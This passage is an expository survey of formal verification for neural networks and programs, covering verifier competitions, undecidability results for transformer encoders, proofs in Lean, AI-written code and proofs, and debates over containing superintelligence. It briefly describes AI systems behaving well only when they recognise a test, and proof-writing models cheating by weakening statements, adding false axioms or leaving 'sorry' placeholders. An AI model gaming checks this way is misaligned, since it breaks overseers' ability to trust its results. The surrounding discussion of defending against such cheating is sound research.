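The 2026 competition had 3,373 test cases in its main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier solved a case by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with repeated splitting and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 cases, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. But 1,080 of the cases use networks with only about 4,000 parameters. It solved all of these and 91% of the rest.

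The next table gives its results on some of the tests.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice meets a stated rule | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifiers of sentences for chatbots | 4,000 | Every point in a region gets the same class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Label withstands changes to between one pixel value and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
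| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label withstands small changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label withstands one-step changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label withstands changes of various sizes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Other tests checked whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable, or whether a network's estimates of an aircraft part's remaining life stay within an expected range.

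A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters but left 77 of 200 cases unsolved for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU is. The results also depend on the choice of cases, because some tests exclude those that simple methods could solve. The shares in the table therefore apply to these tests, not to neural networks in general.

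The sentence classifiers are the closest to the concerns of AI safety. One test set contains questions from people asking a chatbot whether it is human, and another contains requests for medical advice. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network classifies. Marco Casadio and others, who proposed the benchmark, altered each sentence without changing its meaning and drew a box around the resulting points. The verifier then either proved that the network classifies every point in the box correctly or found one that it misclassifies. A proof applies only to the small network and the points in the box, so it does not cover the language model or any rewording that lands outside the box.

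Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid violating input. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, far more than any other. The test's designers warn that it may fail to expose an unsound verifier because they removed most cases with known violations. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 cases with no recorded errors. Its developers produced its code in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check, which would reduce the need to trust the verifier's own code.

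Another gap is that many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while a computer rounds after each operation. If an output is very close to the limit, rounding can push it to the other side. A proof about the exact network may then not hold for the network as it runs, unless the verifier accounts for rounding. PyRAT, which came third, is designed to do so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

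Researchers have begun to apply verification methods to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It checks whether the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that represent an input change slightly. For changes within one small radius, the method certified 54% of the samples using a narrow safety margin and 40% using a wider one. The wider margin was needed to eliminate wrong certificates in the tests. But 150 tests on GPT-2 without a wrong certificate do not prove that the method is sound, and the region around one input includes only a tiny part of what a user could type.

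### Transformer encoders and inputs of any length

So far, the input size has been fixed. A transformer can also take texts of different lengths, and if there is no maximum length, questions about it can again be undecidable even though every run stops. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformer encoders, which read a whole text and return one output. An encoder accepts a text if the output is 1. They asked whether an algorithm can decide if a given encoder accepts any text at all.

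Many verification tasks take this form. For example, an encoder might be required to accept only texts in which a value immediately follows every key. It fails exactly when it accepts some text in which a key has no value immediately after it.

They proved that the question is undecidable for a class of encoders that use hardmax attention, in which each position draws information only from the positions with the highest scores. Small ReLU networks help compute these scores. The encoders also receive each token's position i and the sum of the numbers up to i.

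The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The player has a finite set of tile types, with rules about which types may stand side by side and which may stand one above the other. The player chooses a number of rows and fills a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The first and last tiles must be of given types. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a valid triangle exists, because each row can record the state of a Turing machine at one step and the rules can force the next row to record the following step.

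A text can list the tiles row by row, and Sälzer and colleagues construct an encoder that accepts exactly the texts that list a valid triangle:

1. Two layers work out the row and column of each tile from its position.
2. A third layer compares each tile with its neighbours. Counting rows from 0, a tile in row i at position k has its lower neighbour at position k + i + 1, and attention can look up that position.
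3. A fourth layer combines the results and accepts if no rule is broken.

For example, if rows are counted from 0, the second row is row 1 and occupies positions 2 and 3. The lower neighbour of the tile at position 2 is at position 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, the start of the third row. The encoder finishes after four layers on any given text. But no algorithm can always tell whether an encoder accepts at least one text, because it would then solve the puzzle, and no algorithm can.

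The question remains undecidable if the encoder's precision grows in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to store the row and column numbers without error.

Two restrictions make it decidable:

| Restriction | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Texts of at most n tokens, with n written as n strokes | NP-complete |
| Texts of at most n tokens, with n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
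| Fixed number of bits for every value, with position information that repeats periodically | in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits for every value, with any position information | decidable and NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The hardest of them are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm, which has not been proved for NP-complete problems. How the token limit n is written matters because complexity measures running time relative to the length of the problem's description. A limit of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 tally marks but only ten binary digits, so the same running time is much larger relative to the binary description.

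A fixed number of bits helps because an encoder can then distinguish only a limited number of situations. In the periodic case, Sälzer and colleagues show that any long enough text contains a stretch that does not affect the result. If the encoder accepts the text, it also accepts the text without that stretch, provided that the stretch's length is a multiple of the period. So if an encoder accepts at least one text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the encoder, and an algorithm needs to check only texts up to that length.

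Real models use a fixed number of bits, so the question is decidable for them in principle. The hardness results rely on hardmax, and it is unknown whether they hold for softmax, the smoother version that practical models use. They also concern only methods that are automatic, sound and complete for every encoder in the class, so an incomplete verifier can still succeed on a particular encoder.

### Undecidable, infeasible and checked

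Three claims about verifying an AI system are easy to confuse:

| Claim | Example | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidable | Does an encoder of the class above accept any text, however long? | No algorithm answers correctly for every encoder in the class |
| Decidable but infeasible | Does it accept any text of at most 1,000 tokens? | Trying every text would give the answer, but nobody could wait for it |
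| Checked for this network and this property | Does this network give the same label to every image within one step of this one? | A verifier has proved it or found a violation |

A question about a single encoder, like the one about the Collatz program, is never undecidable. Whether a check is feasible depends on the method and can change. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, checking some properties took days, and other checks never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case, although trying every combination of values for the five 32-bit inputs is still infeasible.

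A check covers only the network and property that were verified. If developers train the network further, its weights change and they have to run the verifier again. They also have to run it again for a different region of inputs, because a proof for the first region doesn't show that the second will pass.

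## Proving a particular program correct in a total language

People can prove that a particular total program is correct, even though no algorithm can decide this for every total program. Total languages suit this work well. In Agda, Rocq or Lean, a programmer writes the program, its specification and the proof in the same language, and the compiler checks the proof.

### Specifications as types

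In most languages a type, such as "list of whole numbers", describes data. In these three languages a type can also be a mathematical statement, and a program of that type is a proof of the statement. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence.

| Statement | What a program of the matching type must supply |
|---|---|
| A and B | a proof of A together with a proof of B |
| If A, then B | a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
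| For every n, P(n) | a function that takes n and returns a proof of P(n) |
| Some n satisfies P | a number n together with a proof of P(n) |
| 1 = 2 | a value of a type that has no values |

The programmer chooses how much a type requires. In a comment on *The halting problem is overstated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader contrasts a function whose type requires only that it return a whole number with one whose type requires a prime. The compiler accepts the second function only if the programmer also proves that the result is prime.

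Rice's theorem is no obstacle here, because the compiler only has to check a proof that someone else has found, not work out for itself whether the program is correct. The post argues that programmers usually have at least an informal proof in mind, since they believe that their programs work. Unless they are mistaken, a compiler could in principle check their reasons. There are exceptions, such as a program that works only if Goldbach's conjecture (the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true, but few people would write one on purpose. A more common difficulty, as the post concedes, is that formal proofs take a lot of work.

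### Why the logic needs termination

To prove something about every natural number by induction, a mathematician proves it for 0 and then shows that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. As a program, such a proof is a recursive function. This one proves that twice any number is even:

```
doubleEven 0       = zeroEven
doubleEven (n + 1) = addTwo (doubleEven n)
```

Here `zeroEven` is a proof that 0 is even, and `addTwo` turns a proof that m is even into a proof that m + 2 is even. The recursive call supplies the assumption about n, and the termination check accepts it because n is smaller than n + 1.

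Now suppose a programmer wants to prove that every number is even, which is false. There is a perfectly good function `subtractTwo` that turns a proof that m + 2 is even into a proof that m is even. With it, the programmer can write:

```
everyEven n = subtractTwo (everyEven (n + 2))
```

The types fit because `everyEven (n + 2)` has the type "n + 2 is even", and `subtractTwo` turns this into "n is even". A compiler that checked only the types would therefore accept `everyEven 7` as a proof that 7 is even. Running it would show the problem, since it calls itself on 9, then 11, then 13, and never returns, but people normally type-check proofs without running them. The termination check rejects the definition because n + 2 is not smaller than n.

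A missing case would be just as harmful. A function that returned a proof of "n is less than 5" for n from 0 to 4, but had no equation for larger numbers, would appear to prove that every number is less than 5.

A proof of one false statement could be used to prove any statement. A function that takes a proof of 1 = 2 has no cases to cover, because its input type has no values, so the compiler lets it return a result of any type. If a loop could pass as a proof of 1 = 2, a programmer could feed it to such a function and obtain a "proof" that `emptySort`, which returns an empty list whatever its input, sorts correctly. The termination check prevents this, so every proof in the language depends on it, but the check doesn't prove that any particular function sorts.

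Termination also matters for the compiler. Lean may check a proof of 2^10 = 1,024 by computing the left side and comparing the result with 1,024. If a type could contain a program that runs forever, the compiler might never finish checking.

Only the logic needs guaranteed termination. The language F*, for example, requires programs that serve as proofs to terminate but lets programmers label others as possibly non-terminating. Lean's `partial` keyword has a similar effect.

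### A sorting function and its proof

A sorted output must be in ascending order and keep the input's elements. To state both parts in Lean, we need two definitions. `count k xs` is the number of times that k occurs in the list xs. `Ordered` holds for the empty list and for any list with one element, and it holds for `x :: y :: rest` if x ≤ y and `y :: rest` is ordered. The claim that `insertionSort` is correct is then a type:

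```
theorem insertionSort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    Ordered (insertionSort xs) ∧
    ∀ k, count k (insertionSort xs) = count k xs
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∀ means "for every". Everything after the first line's final colon is the statement of the theorem, and a program of that type is its proof. Most of the sorting in `insertionSort` happens in its helper `insert`, so most of the proof is about `insert`.

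1. Inserting x adds one x and changes nothing else, so `insert x ys` has the same counts as `x :: ys`. If ys is empty, both lists are [x]. If ys is `y :: rest` and x ≤ y, the two lists are identical. Otherwise `insert` returns `y :: insert x rest`. By the induction assumption, this has the same counts as `y :: x :: rest`, and swapping the first two elements doesn't change any count.
2. Inserting x into an ordered list gives an ordered list. The only case that takes some thought is `y :: insert x rest` with y < x. The induction assumption gives that `insert x rest` is ordered, so we need only show that y is no greater than its first element. That element is either x, which is greater than y, or the first element of rest, which is at least y because `y :: rest` was ordered.
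3. For the whole function, the empty list is immediate. For `x :: rest`, the induction assumption gives that `insertionSort rest` is ordered and has the same counts as rest. Steps 1 and 2 then give both parts of the claim for `insert x (insertionSort rest)`.

Totality simplifies the proof slightly, because `insertionSort rest` always has a value and we can reason about it without adding "if it finishes" at every step.

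Now remove the second part of the specification, so that it requires only an ordered output. The empty list is ordered by definition, so the following is a complete proof for `emptySort`, where `orderedNil` is the proof that [] is ordered:

```
theorem emptySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    Ordered (emptySort xs) := orderedNil
```

Lean accepts it without a warning, because the theorem is true. Replacing the missing part with something weaker only changes which wrong functions pass:

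| Required in addition to ascending order | A function that passes | Its output for [3, 1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | `emptySort` | [] |
| same length as the input | replace every element by 0 | [0, 0, 0] |
| same length, and every element occurs in the input | repeat the smallest element | [1, 1, 1] |
| same elements, each the same number of times | `insertionSort` | [1, 2, 3] |

We can prove that the last row leaves no such gap. An ordered list with the same counts as the input must begin with the input's smallest element, continue with the next smallest, and so on, so only one such list exists. Any two functions that meet the full specification therefore return the same outputs. They may still differ in speed, which the specification does not constrain. Insertion sort can need about 5 × 10^11 comparisons for a list of a million elements.

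### Proofs about programs in ordinary languages

Engineers have also proved large programs correct in languages that allow endless loops. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the part that controls access to memory and hardware) with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues reported a proof, written in another proof assistant, Isabelle, that the C code behaves as an abstract specification requires. The proof also shows that every call to the kernel finishes, which C itself doesn't guarantee.

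Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and methods that later projects could use. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. Testing had already found 16 defects in the code, and the proof effort found 144 more.

The proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the processor all worked correctly. Xavier Leroy's CompCert removes most of the need to trust the compiler. It is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program does, including when the C program runs forever. Leroy wrote most of it in Coq, now called Rocq, and a tool translates it into OCaml so that it can run. In 2009 he reported 42,000 lines of Coq, about three-quarters of them proof, and three person-years of work. In 2011 researchers at the University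 of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 300 previously unknown bugs. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could no longer find wrong machine code. They had earlier found errors in parts that Leroy had not verified.

CompCert is written in a total language, but the programs it compiles are not, and neither is seL4's code. A total language is therefore one way to reach a proof of correctness. It lets engineers write the program and the proof in the same language, and termination needs no separate argument. With or without a total language, most of the work goes into proving properties other than termination.

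### Language models that predict termination

If proofs are hard mainly because of the labour they take, AI systems might reduce that labour. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell if programs terminate. It used 2,328 C programs from the 2025 SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools. About two-thirds of the programs stop on every input. A model could classify each program as always stopping, able to run forever, or unknown.

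The scoring strongly discourages guessing. A correct "always stops" earns 2 points, but the same answer for a program that can run forever loses 32. A correct "can run forever" earns 1 point, but only if the model also supplies a valid witness, a graph describing an endless run that another program can check. An incorrect "can run forever" loses 16. The researchers also sampled ten answers to each question and counted any disagreement among them as "don't know".

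| Model | Score with voting |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 |
| CWM, from Meta | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | 546 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the competition, behind a specialised tool called PROTON. This comparison is only rough, because the specialised tools ran on ordinary processors under fixed limits and the models did not. Voting mattered a great deal for the weaker models. Without it, Qwen3-32B scored 225 and GPT-4o scored −5,145. Scores fell as programs grew longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once.

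The models were much worse at giving evidence. When they correctly answered that a program could run forever, GPT-5 gave a valid witness in only 41.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 40.7%. GPT-5's witnesses always had the right format, so the errors were in their content, but the format may still have contributed to them. On 40 short programs, Sultan and colleagues instead asked for a formula describing the inputs that cause an endless run, such as "x is negative and y is 0". Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 87% of the time, compared with 80% for witness graphs.

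The models did not have to supply evidence when they answered "always stops", even though wrongly giving that answer is the more dangerous mistake. The compiler of a total language requires evidence that a program always stops.

### Accurate, trusted and incomplete

Since no solver can be right about every program, a model that never errs must sometimes decline to answer. In Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper presented at the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, this becomes a claim about AI and people. They use three definitions:

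- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system accurate and trusted in this sense can also reason at human level. Let A be a system that says whether programs always stop. Write a program V that does the following:

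1. Take as input a program text P and a record T of the steps of some computation.
2. If T isn't a genuine record of A examining P and concluding "always stops", return 0.
3. Otherwise, run P on the pair (P, T) and return a different result, such as P's result plus 1.

If A is accurate, V always stops, because step 3 runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always stops. This argument proves to anyone who trusts A that V always stops. But A can never conclude this itself. If it did, there would be a record T of that conclusion, and V, run on the pair (V, T), would have to return a result different from the one it returns.

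This is the diagonal argument that showed why a total language has no ordinary interpreter, with A in place of the compiler.

The theorem is correct, but its practical importance depends on its definition of human-level reasoning, which a system fails to meet if it misses a single problem. V is a contrived program that no one needs A to assess. The human proof also assumes that A is accurate, which may have no proof, so a person who doubts A has no proof about V. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions might allow all three properties together and would still be useful. They also distinguish their result from the arguments of John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who used Gödel's theorem to claim that human minds can do what no machine can. A common reply to Lucas and Penrose is that people cannot be sure their own reasoning is sound.

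### AI systems that write code and proofs

An AI system can propose a program with a proof, and nobody needs to trust the system's judgement because a proof checker rejects the proof if it is wrong. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call this vericoding. A language model receives a formal specification and must produce code with a proof that the code meets it. They collected 12,504 specifications in Lean, Dafny and Verus. In Dafny, programmers write ordinary loops along with conditions that an automatic solver tries to prove, and Verus does the same for Rust. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so these figures don't rank the languages directly, but the solver handles much of the proof in Dafny and Verus, while the author has to write more of it in Lean.

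*VeriContest*, a benchmark built from programming competitions, gives the model only a description in English, so it has to write the specification too. According to *VeriContest* (2026), the models can usually write the code, and the proof is by far the hardest part:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code | 97.51% | 95.43% |
| Write the specification | 57.16% | 27.24% |
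| Prove that given code meets a given specification | 13.82% | 12.52% |
| Do all three for the same problem | 6.76% | 3.58% |

Automated proof is improving quickly, however. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which many copies of Anthropic's Fable-5 model divide a proof among themselves and test steps in Lean. The system proved or disproved the statement in each of the 189 tasks of VERINA, a set of Lean verification problems. The best proof result VERINA's developers reported in 2025 was 4.9%.

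To find harder tasks, Ganguly and colleagues had a model write Rust programs, translated these into Lean automatically and generated statements about them. The translation shows how a total language can handle programs that might loop, by representing a crash or an endless run as a possible result, like any other value. The standard statement of correctness is that the program ends normally with a result that satisfies a condition Q. If Q is simply "true", they note, a proof still shows that the program never crashes or runs forever, but shows nothing about the result.

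The system proved 1,054 of 2,000 such statements, or 52.7%, within 30 minutes each. It proved 84.1% of statements about special cases but only 31.0% of full contracts. Much of the difficulty comes from details that a mathematical version of the program would leave out. For example, the sum of two 32-bit numbers can be too large to fit in 32 bits, so a proof has to show that this never happens in the program, even if it has nothing to do with the answer.

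A model asked to produce a proof may cheat by weakening the statement, assuming something false as an axiom, or leaving Lean's placeholder `sorry` where part of the proof should be. Ganguly's system therefore fixes the statement before the search begins and accepts a proof only if it has no placeholders and uses only approved axioms.

These precautions work only if the statement is right. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with human-written Lean specifications. They found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Another 13 problems had ambiguous English descriptions. The faulty specifications tended to demand too little, for instance by leaving the output unconstrained for some inputs. If experts made mistakes in half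 of the specifications for short exercises, specifications for larger systems need careful checking too.

Specifications that models write have similar faults. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least 0, a function that always returns 0 passes, although the right answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7. Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced an existing method in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes Dafny code that a tool then translates into Python. On one standard benchmark, Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no final condition, so for these the verifier established little more than that the code stops and doesn't crash. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a separately defined specification.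 The paper warns that the other 98.1% aren't necessarily empty, because a condition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification.

They then tested their own method, which requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.48% and 14.82% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. A verified program can fail a test because its specification is wrong, but the tests or the translation could also be at fault.

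### Proofs about an AI system's effects on the world

Some requirements are hard to write as formal specifications. One reader of *The halting problem is overstated* gives the example of an audio compressor. A specification can easily require the output to be much smaller than the input, but no compiler could check that it sounds the same to most listeners, because that depends on human ears and brains. Most of what people want from an AI system is closer to the second requirement.

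In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose to deal with this by extending what the proof is about. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system and its surroundings behave.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

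Suppose a robot arm stops within half a second when someone crosses a light barrier. If nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, a barrier more than 1 metre from the arm guarantees that the arm stops before anyone reaches it. The arithmetic is certain, but the conclusion depends on the assumption about speed, because someone running at 5 metres per second covers 2.5 metres in that half second. Whether the control program always terminates is a small part of the argument, and engineers could settle it in any language.

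Supporters of the approach argue that testing alone cannot protect people from capable adversaries. Someone may find a dangerous input that the testers missed, and an AI system that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test. A proof covers every case in the model, however clever the adversary. Supporters also expect proofs to become easier to produce as AI systems learn to write them, since a small, trusted program can check a proof from an untrusted system. Recent progress in Lean supports this expectation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doesn't ask for a complete model of the world, only one with enough detail for the specification. Where the model is uncertain, it should err on the side of caution if feasible, as an engineer would by assuming that people may run.

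Critics accept that verification works for software, but they object that a proof is about symbols, so it can be no better than the model that connects those symbols to physical events. Even a processor can behave differently from its model. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory. seL4's proof assumed that processors did not allow this, and its developers had to add protection for the affected ones.

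The critics' main examples come from biology. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesizers should run only with a proof that the product is safe for humans. Such a proof would need a model of what an arbitrary DNA sequence can do in a human body. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterial cell with an artificially reduced set of genes, a major achievement at the time. A human body contains over 30 trillion cells, each far more complicated. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares such proposals to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

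A cautious rule can reduce the biology that a proof must cover. An engineer could use current methods to prove that a machine's software makes only sequences on an approved list. But this rule would also block harmless new sequences, and someone would have to decide by other means whether the listed ones are safe. The critics' objection is therefore stronger against the claim that proof can rule out harm from arbitrary new designs than against proofs that a machine respects a limit people have set for other reasons. Even those proofs assume that the hardware works and nobody has tampered with it.

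Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop the approach at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its tools, because general AI systems had improved so fast, and would broaden the tools instead. ARIA later moved the programme's applications towards cybersecurity.

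The revised plan appeared in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the programme's director, explains that £18 million had moved from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example through secure software and infrastructure.

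The programme still aims to cover physical systems. One of its methods uses certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number that falls as the system moves, until it settles. An engineer who finds one for a power grid's controller has proved that the modelled grid returns to a stable state after a disturbance. A Lyapunov function proves stability in roughly the way a decreasing measure proves termination. AI systems could search for these functions, and a simple program could check them. As with the light barrier, the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is.

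Both sides now favour some of the same work. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to produce formally verified software but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds tools that help people examine these, for instance by finding counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and methods for deciding whose preferences a specification should reflect.

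## Proposals to make AI systems halt

The proposal to build AI systems that always halt responds to an older argument that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently powerful AI system. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known version of this argument. It considers whether a control program could let a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more intelligent than any human, run exactly when running it would harm nobody.

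### The argument that containment is impossible

The control program needs a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running program R on data D harms humans. To show that no algorithm computes Harm, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the programming language has an operation HarmHumans, which harms people and finishes in finite time. For any program *a* and input *x*, they write a program that first runs *a* on *x*, cut off from the outside world, and then runs HarmHumans. This program harms people exactly when *a* stops on *x*, so an algorithm for Harm would solve the halting problem.

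That result concerns arbitrary programs. To apply it to a single AI system, they assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program on any input. One fixed system can then receive infinitely many inputs, and no algorithm can decide for every input whether the system will do harm. They conclude that a practical control program will, at best, have a small but positive error rate.

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied in February 2021 with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. They object that engineers care about particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and some programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. They recognise that this reply fails if the AI system can run any program, because predicting its behaviour is then as hard as predicting arbitrary programs. But they reject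 that assumption, arguing that engineers could design an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want solved do not require it to. They concede that such a system might still be hard to predict in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricted programs and thought them useless here. They wrote that formal verification works for tasks such as train scheduling, but that machines that help with epidemics, poverty and climate change need a Turing-complete language and the state of the world as input. The step-limit construction weakens this argument, because a system that could simulate any program for at most 10^36 steps would be as useful against an epidemic as one with no limit. For the same reason, it would be no easier to predict. Giving up Turing-completeness therefore avoids the theorem while losing almost no usefulness, but it adds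 almost no safety unless the designers restrict the system much further.

They illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that, among all machines with the same number of states, writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size, and about 40 five-state machines had resisted analysis when they wrote. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state machines with a proof checked in Coq, now Rocq. The general problem is still undecidable, but a fixed part of it turned out to be solvable, as CSER's reply would lead one to expect, although even the five-state machines took about six decades.

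*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) repeats the general argument, using the theorems of Gödel and Turing to claim that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But expressiveness alone does not make every run unpredictable. A Python interpreter can run any program, yet anyone can predict what it does with the countdown program.

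### Traits that depend on how a program works

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Matthew Fox disputes the use of Rice's theorem. The theorem covers only semantic traits, and Fox calls all others syntactic. Any trait that includes a limit on running time is syntactic, because a programmer can add useless steps to a machine without changing its outputs.

Fox conjectures that intelligence and morality both include such limits. He imagines a driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and an oncoming car. An algorithm that makes the best choice a minute later has not acted morally. He also thinks that a contained machine must keep secrets out of both its output and its working memory, where an observer could read them. If so, Rice's theorem does not show that containment is undecidable,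 and he considers the question open.

His objection to the use of Rice's theorem is right, but a direct argument from the halting problem still shows that both kinds of trait are undecidable. Suppose a program, on an input of size n, simulates a machine M for n steps. If M has halted by then, the program keeps running until it exceeds its time limit. Otherwise it stops at once. If the limit leaves enough time for the simulation, the program respects it on every input exactly when M never halts. For containment, suppose a program simulates M in a notation containing nothing secret and prints a secret if M halts. It is contained exactly when M never halts. Whether a program meets a deadline on one given input is decidable, since a computer can run the program until the deadline and check.

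### Building from verified parts

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can check arbitrary AI models and conclude that engineers should design the guarantee into the model from the start. They divide alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue its intended objectives, into two parts. Outer alignment means stating the objective correctly, which in their setting means writing the judge function. Inner alignment means ensuring that the model implements the stated objective. A model that lacks inner alignment might behave as intended during training but pursue something else in use. They assume a correct judge exists and concentrate on inner alignment.

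One proposal starts from a finite set of models that provably have the desired property and operations that provably preserve it. Any system assembled from them in finitely many steps also has the property. Halting fits this scheme well because each layer of a neural network finishes, so any finite stack of layers finishes.

Acceptability to a judge is harder to preserve when functions are combined. Suppose a program corrects thermometer readings, and the judge accepts an output if it differs from the input by at most 1 degree. A function that adds 1 degree always passes, but applying it twice adds 2 degrees and always fails. Engineers would therefore need operations that preserve acceptability when combined, and finding them is most of the work. The paper gives two concrete examples, halting and a function that keeps a confidence score between 0 and 1, and leaves the application to language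 models for future work.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reports the same problem for agents, which are AI systems that act by running tools such as other programs. Agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely when they work together.

### What halting makes decidable

Melo and colleagues give neural networks as their main example. If the inputs have a fixed length of L bits, an exhaustive check takes 2^L runs, which they call decidable but intractable. They also claim more broadly that guaranteed halting makes other non-trivial properties decidable, including alignment. This broader claim requires a limit on input length, as in their example, because without one no algorithm can tell for every halting program whether its outputs always pass the check.

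According to the paper, guaranteed halting does not make a system aligned, but it does make alignment a question that an algorithm could answer. The paper calls this "a desirable starting point" for further work.

One suggestion for reducing the computation is to check whole regions in which the network is linear, so that one calculation covers many inputs. This works if the judge is simple, for instance if it accepts every output below 1.5. If the judge is an arbitrary program, its verdict may change within a region, and the method no longer reduces the computation.

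Their informal proof of undecidability assumes a verifier that always halts and says whether any given model passes the judge on every input. They then build an adversary, a model that runs the verifier on the adversary's own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts, so the verifier is wrong about it. Because the verifier always halts, the adversary does too. The proof therefore also shows, though they do not say so, that no such verifier can be right about all the models that halt.

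A limit on running time does exclude the adversary, because no model restricted to T steps can finish consulting a verifier that needs more than T. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads a program written by an AI assistant and decides whether it may run. If the rules concern only the program's first T steps, the gatekeeper can always decide by running the program for T steps in isolation. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a program could then consult it and still have time to do the opposite.

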